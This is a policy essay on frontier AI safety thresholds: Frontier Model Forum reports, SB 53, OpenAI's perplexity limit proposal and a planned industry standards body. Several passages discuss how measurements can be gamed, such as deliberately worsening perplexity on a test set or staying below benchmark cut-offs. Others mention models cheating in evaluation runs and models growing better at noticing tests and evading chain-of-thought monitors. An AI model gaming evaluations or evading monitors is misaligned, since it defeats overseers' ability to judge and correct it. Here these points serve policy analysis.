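The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to check whether a model has a dangerous capability. The least demanding is a relative assessment, which compares the new model with one the developer has already evaluated, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes a few days. The developer can stop there if the new model scores below a model it considered safe without safeguards. It can also stop if the new model scores about the same as one it made safe with safeguards, as long as it will use those safeguards again.

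A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause a catastrophe, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. This can take a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates. The forum considers simulations the most direct measure of risk, but too expensive to run on every model.

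The forum's advice on elicitation is sensible. It recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, working with the staff who handle the last stages of training, and matching the effort a real attacker would make. Because people find better prompts and tools after a release, it also advises testers to leave "buffer room" or treat their results as valid for a limited time. But it doesn't say how large the buffer should be or how long a result should last, so a company that left a 5% buffer could say it was following the advice. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, which outsiders could at least ask about.

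Developers also choose the pass mark. The forum suggests that if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, this is evidence that the bottleneck remains. It acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. It also says that deciding what level of performance counts as a meaningful reduction in barriers is one of the hardest parts of the assessment.

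Preregistration (writing down the scoring criteria and analysis plan before a test begins) would address one of the largest problems with scoring conventions. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating runs, and an analyst who picks such a rule after seeing the runs is effectively picking the result. The forum argues well for preregistration but says only that some developers "may also at times choose" it. It adds that preregistration may be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment while running it. This is a real problem, but a company could deal with it by publishing the original plan along with any changes.

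The forum introduces each of its five chapters of practical advice by saying that developers may adapt the advice to their circumstances. It also accepts that other methods may be equally valid if they rigorously connect evidence to safety conclusions. This flexibility is reasonable while the science is young, but it means an outsider would find it very hard to show that a company had departed from the forum's recommendations.

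### Static and marginal baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold, applied in sequence. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" if it could help cause extreme harm when deployed without additional safeguards. Crossing it leads to closer assessment and perhaps stronger protections, but not necessarily to a halt. The developer then decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to continue training or deployment. A pause depends on this second judgement, which the Forum's members word loosely. For example, Amazon's safeguards must "appropriately mitigate" the risk, and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce potential harms".

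To apply such words, a developer must decide what to compare the risk with. A static baseline is the level of risk at a fixed date, such as 2023. A marginal baseline is what people can already do with available tools, including rival models. The forum calls the choice between them an open question and warns that marginal baselines may allow "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

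An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2023. Under a marginal rule, a company must halt if its model adds at least 30 successes to the number possible with the best available tool. Under a static rule, it must halt if successes have risen by at least 100 since 2023. Five companies then release models in turn, each of which adds 20 successes.

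| Release | Successes per 1,000 novices | Rise over best available tool (halt at 30) | Rise since 2023 (halt at 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 20, pass | 20, pass |
| Second | 140 | 20, pass | 40, pass |
| Third | 160 | 20, pass | 60, pass |
| Fourth | 180 | 20, pass | 80, pass |
| Fifth | 200 | 20, pass | 100, halt |

All five releases pass the marginal test, although twice as many novices now succeed as in 2023. The marginal rule limits only what each release adds, so any number of further releases of the same size would also pass, and the total would keep rising. Risk grows faster if each release raises it by a fixed percentage, since five increases of 20% multiply it by about 2.5. The rule also treats the same total differently depending on how companies reach it. A company that went from 100 successes to 200 in a single release would have to halt, so it would have a reason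 to split the release into smaller steps.

But a static baseline can produce a halt that protects almost nobody. Suppose a careless company publishes a freely downloadable model that raises the number of successes to 200. A careful company could then release an equally capable model and add little risk, because novices can already use the first one. The forum objects to static baselines on similar grounds. It says a developer that uses one could be at a disadvantage against rivals with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to keep using it without industry-wide or international standards. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The objection is less convincing if the careless company's model runs only on the company's own servers. The company could later withdraw the model or improve its safeguards, leaving the second model as the main source of help.

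In June 2025 the forum's members had not settled on one approach. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with existing tools. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment, but it could reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Google and OpenAI also had provisions that depended on other developers' behaviour. The forum suggests that companies could promise to be at least as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to know what that baseline is. This would stop one company from undercutting the rest, but it would not help if the whole group had let the baseline fall.

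A rule could combine a marginal test for each release with a static ceiling on total risk. In the example, however, only the fifth company would have to halt, even though the other four had contributed just as much to the risk. A company has little reason to accept such a ceiling unless its competitors must accept it too, so companies probably can't solve the problem by drafting their individual policies better.

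Relative assessments can hide the same kind of drift. If a model seems far from a threshold, the forum accepts skipping in-depth testing when the model improves only modestly on an earlier one. A developer that always compared its newest model with the previous one could accumulate many modest gains before testing in depth. The forum says many developers guard against this by setting in advance a performance gain or a period of time that triggers fuller testing, however far away the threshold seems.

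### What the members agree on about cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two thresholds that recur in its members' policies. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. An AI system reaches the second if it can conduct a complete attack without human help.

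The forum recommends a holistic judgement based on several evaluations, because one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed either threshold. It lists five tasks whose completion would be a strong warning sign, from planning an attack to carrying one out alone against a well-defended target. It suggests checking whether the model does these "significantly better than other available baseline resources", which is a marginal comparison. The forum had called the choice of baseline unresolved eight months earlier, and it doesn't specify here whether those resources include rival AI models.

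The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that several questions remain undecided. Members use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without a shared definition, and they have not agreed on what "state of the art" security means. Their elicitation methods differ enough to make results hard to compare. The forum considers it unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Most of the policies say little about skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the greatest harm. Several companies use graded levels that trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable, but the forum recommends no particular margin between the levels.

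The members are far from a common standard for testing. The forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that members have cited in their own documents. Only two are cited by more than one company, each by three. One of the two, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix ordinary software problems. The list is not comprehensive, but it suggests that the companies agree much more about which dangers to name than about how to measure them.

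### How shared practice acquires legal force

Companies can ignore the forum's reports without penalty, but legislators have begun to refer to the kind of practice they describe. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework and to describe how they define their thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

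According to the bill's official summary, hosted by CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This duty to explain is weaker than a duty to adopt them. But if a company writes a forum recommendation into its framework, the law requires it to implement that recommendation. The company can also tell the Attorney General that it followed the industry consensus, and a report by six of the leading developers is an obvious source for that consensus.

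The reference to industry consensus also lets the content of the law change without a vote. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 is hard to update. The law anticipates that it may become outdated, but only requires an agency to report on this each year. Referring to industry consensus partly solves this problem, because the consensus can change as the technology does, but the companies that the law regulates would be the ones changing it. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them, though it suggests that these standards could draw on best practices from the industry's own commitments.

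Audits could give the industry's texts more influence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) noted that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits. An auditor needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can check whether the company kept its promises, but not whether the promises were strong enough. If it is industry practice, a company could pass by being as lenient as its competitors.

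Newsom had asked for the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments "trust but verify" by using the industry's expertise and having independent people check its claims. They don't want risk evaluations to be "solely controlled by and visible to those with commercial interests". They say it is too early to know whether the companies' published frameworks will lead to real accountability. The forum's capability report covers industry expertise much better than independent checking, since it leaves third-party assessments to future reports.

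Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", but they mean risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines, rather than risks beyond those of rival models. In the example above, their definition would be much closer to the static rule, under which the fifth company has to halt. A legislator who copied the word "marginal" without the definition could end up with the opposite result.

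### A starting text for regulators

The best defence of the forum's work is that it makes companies' practices easier to compare. Before the cyber report, a regulator had to find and read six policies to compare six companies' thresholds. The forum put the relevant passages in one table, so it is easy to see that Meta specifies a fully patched corporate network while Google DeepMind refers to "sufficient uplift". However, the table dates quickly. Anthropic replaced its entire policy eleven days after the report came out.

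Regulators could also build on the reports. They could require preregistration, set a minimum buffer, or insist on tests with a model that rarely refuses, and the forum has already explained why each practice is useful. Companies would find it awkward to call a requirement unworkable after describing it as good practice themselves. Writing rules from scratch would take longer and might produce rules that nobody could carry out.

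The risk is that regulators will adopt the text without making those edits. The reports define detailed terms for tests and thresholds but include almost no numbers that could force a company to stop. The forum says the level of acceptable risk should come from public debate and suitable governance structures, so a regulator who filled in the numbers would be doing what the forum asked.

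## OpenAI's proposal to set common limits by perplexity

The Frontier Model Forum's reports left others to set the numerical thresholds. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers across the industry should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also proposed that they agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step, although they show competitors how far the company has got.

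Altman and Brockman took up the idea in their post for OpenAI on 30 November. They want "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

### How the score works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters and often whole words. In an example from Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), the GPT-5 tokenizer turns " the token" into two numbers, 290 and 6602. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, testers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural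 logarithm, and average over the text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, tᵢ is the token at position i, and L is the log-perplexity, measured in nats per token. A token the model gave a 100% chance adds nothing to the sum, one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.3. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

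OpenAI gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports two more values from the essay.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token (e^−L) | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
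| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Unknown "further transformative capabilities" |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says that after the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

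Pachocki bases his case for the metric on how companies build these models. They first train a predictor on a huge body of text, then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out abilities it already has. Tests of particular abilities go out of date, and developers may not be testing for the next dangerous one. A prediction score also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

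Another advantage of the score over dangerous-capability evaluations is that nobody has to find the best prompts, build a harness or decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. A company can also compute the score during training, so it could stop before it had a finished model to test.

But the score doesn't show which harm a limit would prevent. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and his 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation from recent progress. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities. That is reasonable, but it gives a committee no technical reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.72, and companies close to the limit would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower number.

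### Same predictions, different tokens

Suppose models A and B predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well. Each assigns the whole text a probability of e^−200, which is a total loss of 200 nats. A's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, and B's splits it into 300.

| | Total | Tokens | Nats per token | Limit of 0.70 per token | Nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 nats | 250 | 0.80 | continues | 0.20 |
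| Model B | 200 nats | 300 | 0.67 | halts | 0.20 |

B has to halt only because its tokens are shorter. A could keep improving until its total fell 12.5%, to 175 nats. On OpenAI's scale, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 is about 12%, so the choice of tokenizer gives A room to improve by about as much.

David Manheim raised this problem on LessWrong the day the essay appeared, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

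They are right about the arithmetic. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, because the text has the same number of bytes for everyone. A limit of 0.175 nats per byte would mean 0.70 nats per token for A and 0.58 for B. A neutral author could put this in one line of a standard, and the phrase "perplexity and other measurements" is broad enough to include it. Manheim still has a point about procedure, because someone making a good-faith effort at a common rule shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

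If the rule did measure perplexity per token, a company could also postpone its own halt by choosing a larger vocabulary. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and a larger one usually covers the same text with fewer tokens, which raises the perplexity per token. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of online notes on the measure, warns that a change in vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity, and rules out comparisons across vocabularies. Researchers normally worry about misleadingly low scores, but a higher score would help a company facing a halt because it makes the model look less capable.

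The same problem may affect OpenAI's published curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer represents the same code with fewer tokens, the later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

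### A test made of OpenAI's own code

OpenAI computes its perplexity scores on text from its internal codebase that it held out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot, which keeps the difficulty constant across models. Other companies are also unlikely to have trained on the code, since it is private.

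However, OpenAI may have trained its models on other code written by the same engineers in the same style. If so, its models would score better than equally capable models from other companies, and those companies would reach the limit later. Perplexity on code also measures only some of the capabilities people fear. A model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at biology could stay above the perplexity limit for a long time.

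A company could do this on purpose. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include in the training mix as a normal part of pretraining. A developer close to the limit could leave out code that resembles the test, with little loss that its customers would notice. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it must be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Manheim answered that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, but agreed that a company could trivially game it by sabotaging its model's performance on a given dataset.

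A neutral author could remove much of this problem by assembling secret texts from several fields and replacing them regularly. It would have to run some older models on each new set to convert the old limit to the new scale. But calculating the score requires the probabilities the model assigns to the test text, so either the developer gives the author access to its unreleased model or the author gives the developer the text. A developer with the text can work out what to leave out of its training data.

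The standard would also need to specify how much surrounding code the model may read before it makes a prediction. In Patel's interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Douglas, a researcher who had worked on Google's Gemini, said that showing a model millions of tokens from a codebase made it dramatically better at predicting the next one. People would normally expect such a gain only from a much larger model. A company that wanted to stay above the limit could therefore show its model only a few lines at a time. Whoever writes the standard can easily prevent this by prescribing the amount.

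A harder problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what programmers type is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor, according to the list of limitations that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces from the essay. Suppose the floor is 0.60. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.70 has eliminated half of its avoidable error, and another 0.05 would eliminate half of the rest. If the floor is 0.40, the same step from 0.80 to 0.70 eliminates only a quarter. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow a bigger leap each time, and a neutral author couldn't space them properly without estimating the floor.

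The measurements would also need to be precise. The window that worries Pachocki is 0.02 wide, a quarter of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data.

### Progress after pretraining

OpenAI's scores are for base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. Scoring finished models instead could allow a model to pass under a rule that would have stopped its base model. Later training rewards good answers rather than accurate predictions of arbitrary text, so it can raise a model's log-perplexity while making the model more capable.

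Scoring the base model requires a definition of when pretraining ends, and Pachocki concedes that new algorithms can blur the distinction between phases. A company could stop at 0.71, declare pretraining complete, and continue training on similar data under a different name. A neutral author could prevent this by requiring companies to record the score throughout training and applying the limit to the lowest score recorded.

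A limit based only on perplexity would not capture what models gain from reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. Mowshowitz reads the published curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit might not have restricted any of that progress.

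Raschka is still fascinated by how well the score tracks perceived performance in practice. He describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the harness as letting it apply it. On this view, a low score is a warning about the abilities later training might bring out, but it doesn't show how much the company has already brought out.

The only remedy is to add other tests, which both OpenAI posts propose. But those tests would require the choices about elicitation and scoring that perplexity avoids. If a halt required a model to cross both the perplexity limit and a capability threshold, the more lenient measurement would determine when the halt began. If crossing either one was enough, a company would have to weaken both to delay the halt. OpenAI has not said which rule it would use.

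### Compute caps

Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power a developer may use. He considers perplexity a bad way to cap capabilities and thinks that capping the capabilities of new models is the wrong approach. While a company waited below a perplexity limit, its researchers could keep finding better algorithms, and those advances could all take effect at once if the pause ended or a rival such as China stole them. A compute cap also slows the research if it covers experiments as well as training runs. His second choice is deployment lags, which are required delays before a company puts a model to use.

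A compute cap would be easier for outsiders to check, because they can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing what a model can do. It would also leave less of the measurement for a developer to define, since adding up computing operations doesn't require a tokenizer or a secret test set, although someone still has to decide which operations count.

The main argument against a cap on computing power is that companies keep getting more out of the same hardware. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years under a fixed cap, a company could train a model as if it had nine times as much computing power, and a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year to prevent any growth. Someone would have to estimate that rate, and the companies hold the best evidence for it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus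 made a similar point in favour of OpenAI's idea. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a later version of Mowshowitz's post, notes that Tenobrus was speaking personally. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development, but considered it "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

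If the avalanche of new training methods that Pachocki fears occurred, a compute cap would do worst and a perplexity limit would do best, because better methods would improve the perplexity score without anyone having to estimate their effect. Stein-Perlman would presumably reply that a cap on research computing makes the avalanche less likely to start. A regulator could use both measures, since they cover different failures.

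### When could a company continue?

Pachocki suggests that developers could pass the first limit once they reach a concrete milestone, "such as the development of a successor to CoT monitors". CoT monitors check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. He expects them to become less reliable and models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them. Altman and Brockman likewise want the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

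Tying the two together makes sense because a model that is harder to monitor is more dangerous at the same level of ability. But a company could announce a "successor" monitor that barely works. A usable resumption condition would state what share of planted misbehaviour the new monitor must catch, how many false alarms it may raise, and who plants the misbehaviour. Otherwise the developer could meet the condition with a test it designed itself. Monitoring also wouldn't help much if thieves copied the model and ran it on their own machines.

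Stein-Perlman's more basic objection is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and that this is unlikely to change soon. If he is right, an honest judge might never let anyone past the first limit. Companies would then press for a weaker condition because they would have large sums tied up in idle projects.

### The answers from other developers

Microsoft responded within about a day. According to the Chinese news report *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* (IT之家), its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, backed the call for transparency and promised to share the company's pretraining progress on a test set that both companies hold out of training. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a score of 0.819, which Suleyman placed "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft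 Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). Publishing a score is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop at a set score, and none of these reports mentions Microsoft accepting such a limit.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Suleyman does not consider scores from different laboratories directly comparable. It also cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. That is true, but it matters more to someone choosing a product than to someone setting a pause threshold, because a model can state falsehoods and still be very good at breaking into computers.

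Ajeya Cotra of METR was glad OpenAI had published its scores and hoped other companies would do the same. She called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes for pacing AI. On 30 November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. He wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative metric.

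OpenAI does not seem to have chosen perplexity to protect itself. It is ahead of Microsoft on OpenAI's own test set, so it would probably reach a limit of 0.70 first and have to wait while Microsoft caught up. The disclosure also helped OpenAI's competitors. However, a limit counted per token would make Anthropic halt sooner, and OpenAI's private code was the first shared test simply because OpenAI already had it. Microsoft was using it too within about a day.

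Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for it, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not say how to measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman acknowledged that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". They did not say who would exercise that judgment or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit.

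## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI's proposal did not specify who would interpret a shared limit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an organisation that could do so, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to press reports, its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting by companies, and the qualifications of outside auditors. The authority could also choose among candidate measures such as perplexity. The original idea was a private body under federal supervision, but by September 2026 the companies intended to go ahead without a supervisor.

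### How the plan lost its supervisor

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the authority in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to create a body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA also licenses securities professionals and watches the markets for manipulation, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

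The idea quickly won support. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that the SEC would oversee. The SEC is a financial regulator and so an odd choice to supervise AI tests, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body.

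On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that the three companies were pressing ahead "on their own, without government oversight". They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

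Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the supervised version stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, covering the same report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. These details all come from The Information's unnamed sources.

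None of the companies appears to have announced the standards body's launch by early December 2026. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of Google DeepMind and planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he backed a set of accountability principles at Buckingham Palace, where executives from OpenAI and Anthropic were also present, but the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis's essay and the September reports therefore remain the only sources on the standards body's design, and the companies may have changed the design since.

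### Who would write the tests and set the pass mark

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Companies' plan, September 2026 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the standards | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body | FINRA, with SEC approval |
| Pass mark | Not specified | Benchmarks for the companies' existing commitments | FINRA's rules, with SEC approval |
| Board | Majority independent | Not reported | More public than industry members |
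| Does its own testing | Yes, partly with federal agencies | Undecided | Yes, it examines firms |
| Power to stop a company | None at first, later a block on US deployment | Not set out | Can suspend or expel members |
| Supervisor | Federal government | None | SEC |

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would choose a set of general benchmarks and a qualifying score for each. Only models that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class" and go through the safety tests. The entry benchmarks would therefore matter as much as the safety tests. For example, a specialised biology model might score too low on general benchmarks to face any test of biological danger. Elicitation would matter too, since a model like GPT-6 Astra could qualify with one harness but not with another.

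Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier designation, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He is probably right while testing is voluntary. But if failing a safety test could keep a model off the market, a developer close to the entry score would have a reason to stay below it.

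Hassabis wants developers to help write the tests at first. He wants the body eventually to be able to create its own secret tests without them, so that companies can't train their models to do well on the tests. He also wants the tests to become compulsory once the body has shown that they are "effective and robust", and he thinks this change "could quickly follow". If the tests become compulsory before the body can write its own, American law would require models to pass tests that their developers had helped to write.

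He doesn't say what score would count as passing. A high score on a test of hacking skill is a sign of danger, so the body would have to decide which scores are too high for release, or which safeguards would make a high score acceptable. Either decision involves a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, which technical expertise can inform but not settle.

The companies' plan would leave more of this judgement with them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the new body would mainly set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies have already made in public. This could still be an improvement. OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't define a "hardened" system. A shared benchmark could list the defences such a system must have, so that OpenAI could no longer decide after a test that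 the target had been too easy. But the company could still amend the commitment itself, as Anthropic did when it made its pledge to pause depend on its rivals.

The working group planning the body had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. If it only publishes methods, developers or their contractors would still choose the prompts and tools, and weak testing would be hard to detect from the results. 李 reports that some members wanted the body to supplement the government's existing tests because they doubted the government had enough resources to test increasingly complex models.

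### What approval by the SEC does

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. Under the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC and explain its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal for public comment and may approve it only if it is consistent with the law. The SEC normally has 45 days after publication to act, but it can extend the process to 240 days. Some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

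A similar step could catch many of the choices that delay a pause. Suppose a developer-run standards body proposed counting every cheating run as a failure. It would have to publish and defend the rule. METR, whose estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how such runs were counted, could point out how much the rule matters. A public official would then have to accept or reject it and give reasons. The developers couldn't settle the matter in private, but they would still have the advantage of writing the first draft, because everyone else would be arguing about their wording.

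Requiring the supervisor's approval would delay updates to the tests. Hassabis suggests updating them about every three months. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 30% in 45 days and almost fourfold in 240 days. A test that went through the longest version of the SEC's process could be out of date before it was approved. The supervisor could avoid most of this problem by approving only the pass mark, the scoring convention and the minimum elicitation effort, and letting the body replace individual test questions without approval. Those three rules determine when a halt occurs, and they should need to change less often than the questions.

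Approving a good rule also does little to ensure that it is applied. Kahn describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, and it judged the brokerages from public information, so its count is open to dispute. Still, the case resembles a pause threshold that no model is ever officially found to cross. A broker can appeal to the SEC against a FINRA penalty, but a customer who thinks FINRA should have imposed one has no similar appeal. A standards body for AI would need some way for outsiders to challenge a finding that a model is safe.

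The SEC would also have struggled to judge AI tests on their merits, since the body was to be placed there for reasons of legal authority, according to Kahn's account of Bloomberg's report. A supervisor that cannot tell a strong elicitation method from a weak one might approve whatever the developers file, and the published comments would then be more useful than its approval.

### A majority of independent members

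In his essay, Hassabis says only that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In his interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Industry and government would also have seats.

A majority can reject a bad standard if its members recognise it as bad. They would probably vote on drafts that staff had prepared from evidence supplied mainly by the companies. A famous computer scientist might not know that enabling two settings can triple a model's score, and the people who do know tend to work for the developer. Independent board members would therefore need their own technical staff and direct access to the models. Otherwise the companies could influence the board by choosing what to show it.

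The September reports name candidates for senior jobs but do not describe the board. According to 李, the people being considered for chief executive, chair and other posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The candidates for science adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some had not been formally approached.

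Barnes and Christiano would bring the expertise needed to notice a weak test, and METR has published results that embarrassed OpenAI. The field is so small that Christiano could be advising both the private standards body and the public testing centre while helping to govern a company that both assess. He could step down from one role to take another. But a rule that excluded everyone with past ties to a developer would leave few people able to write the standards.

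### Could the body stop a model?

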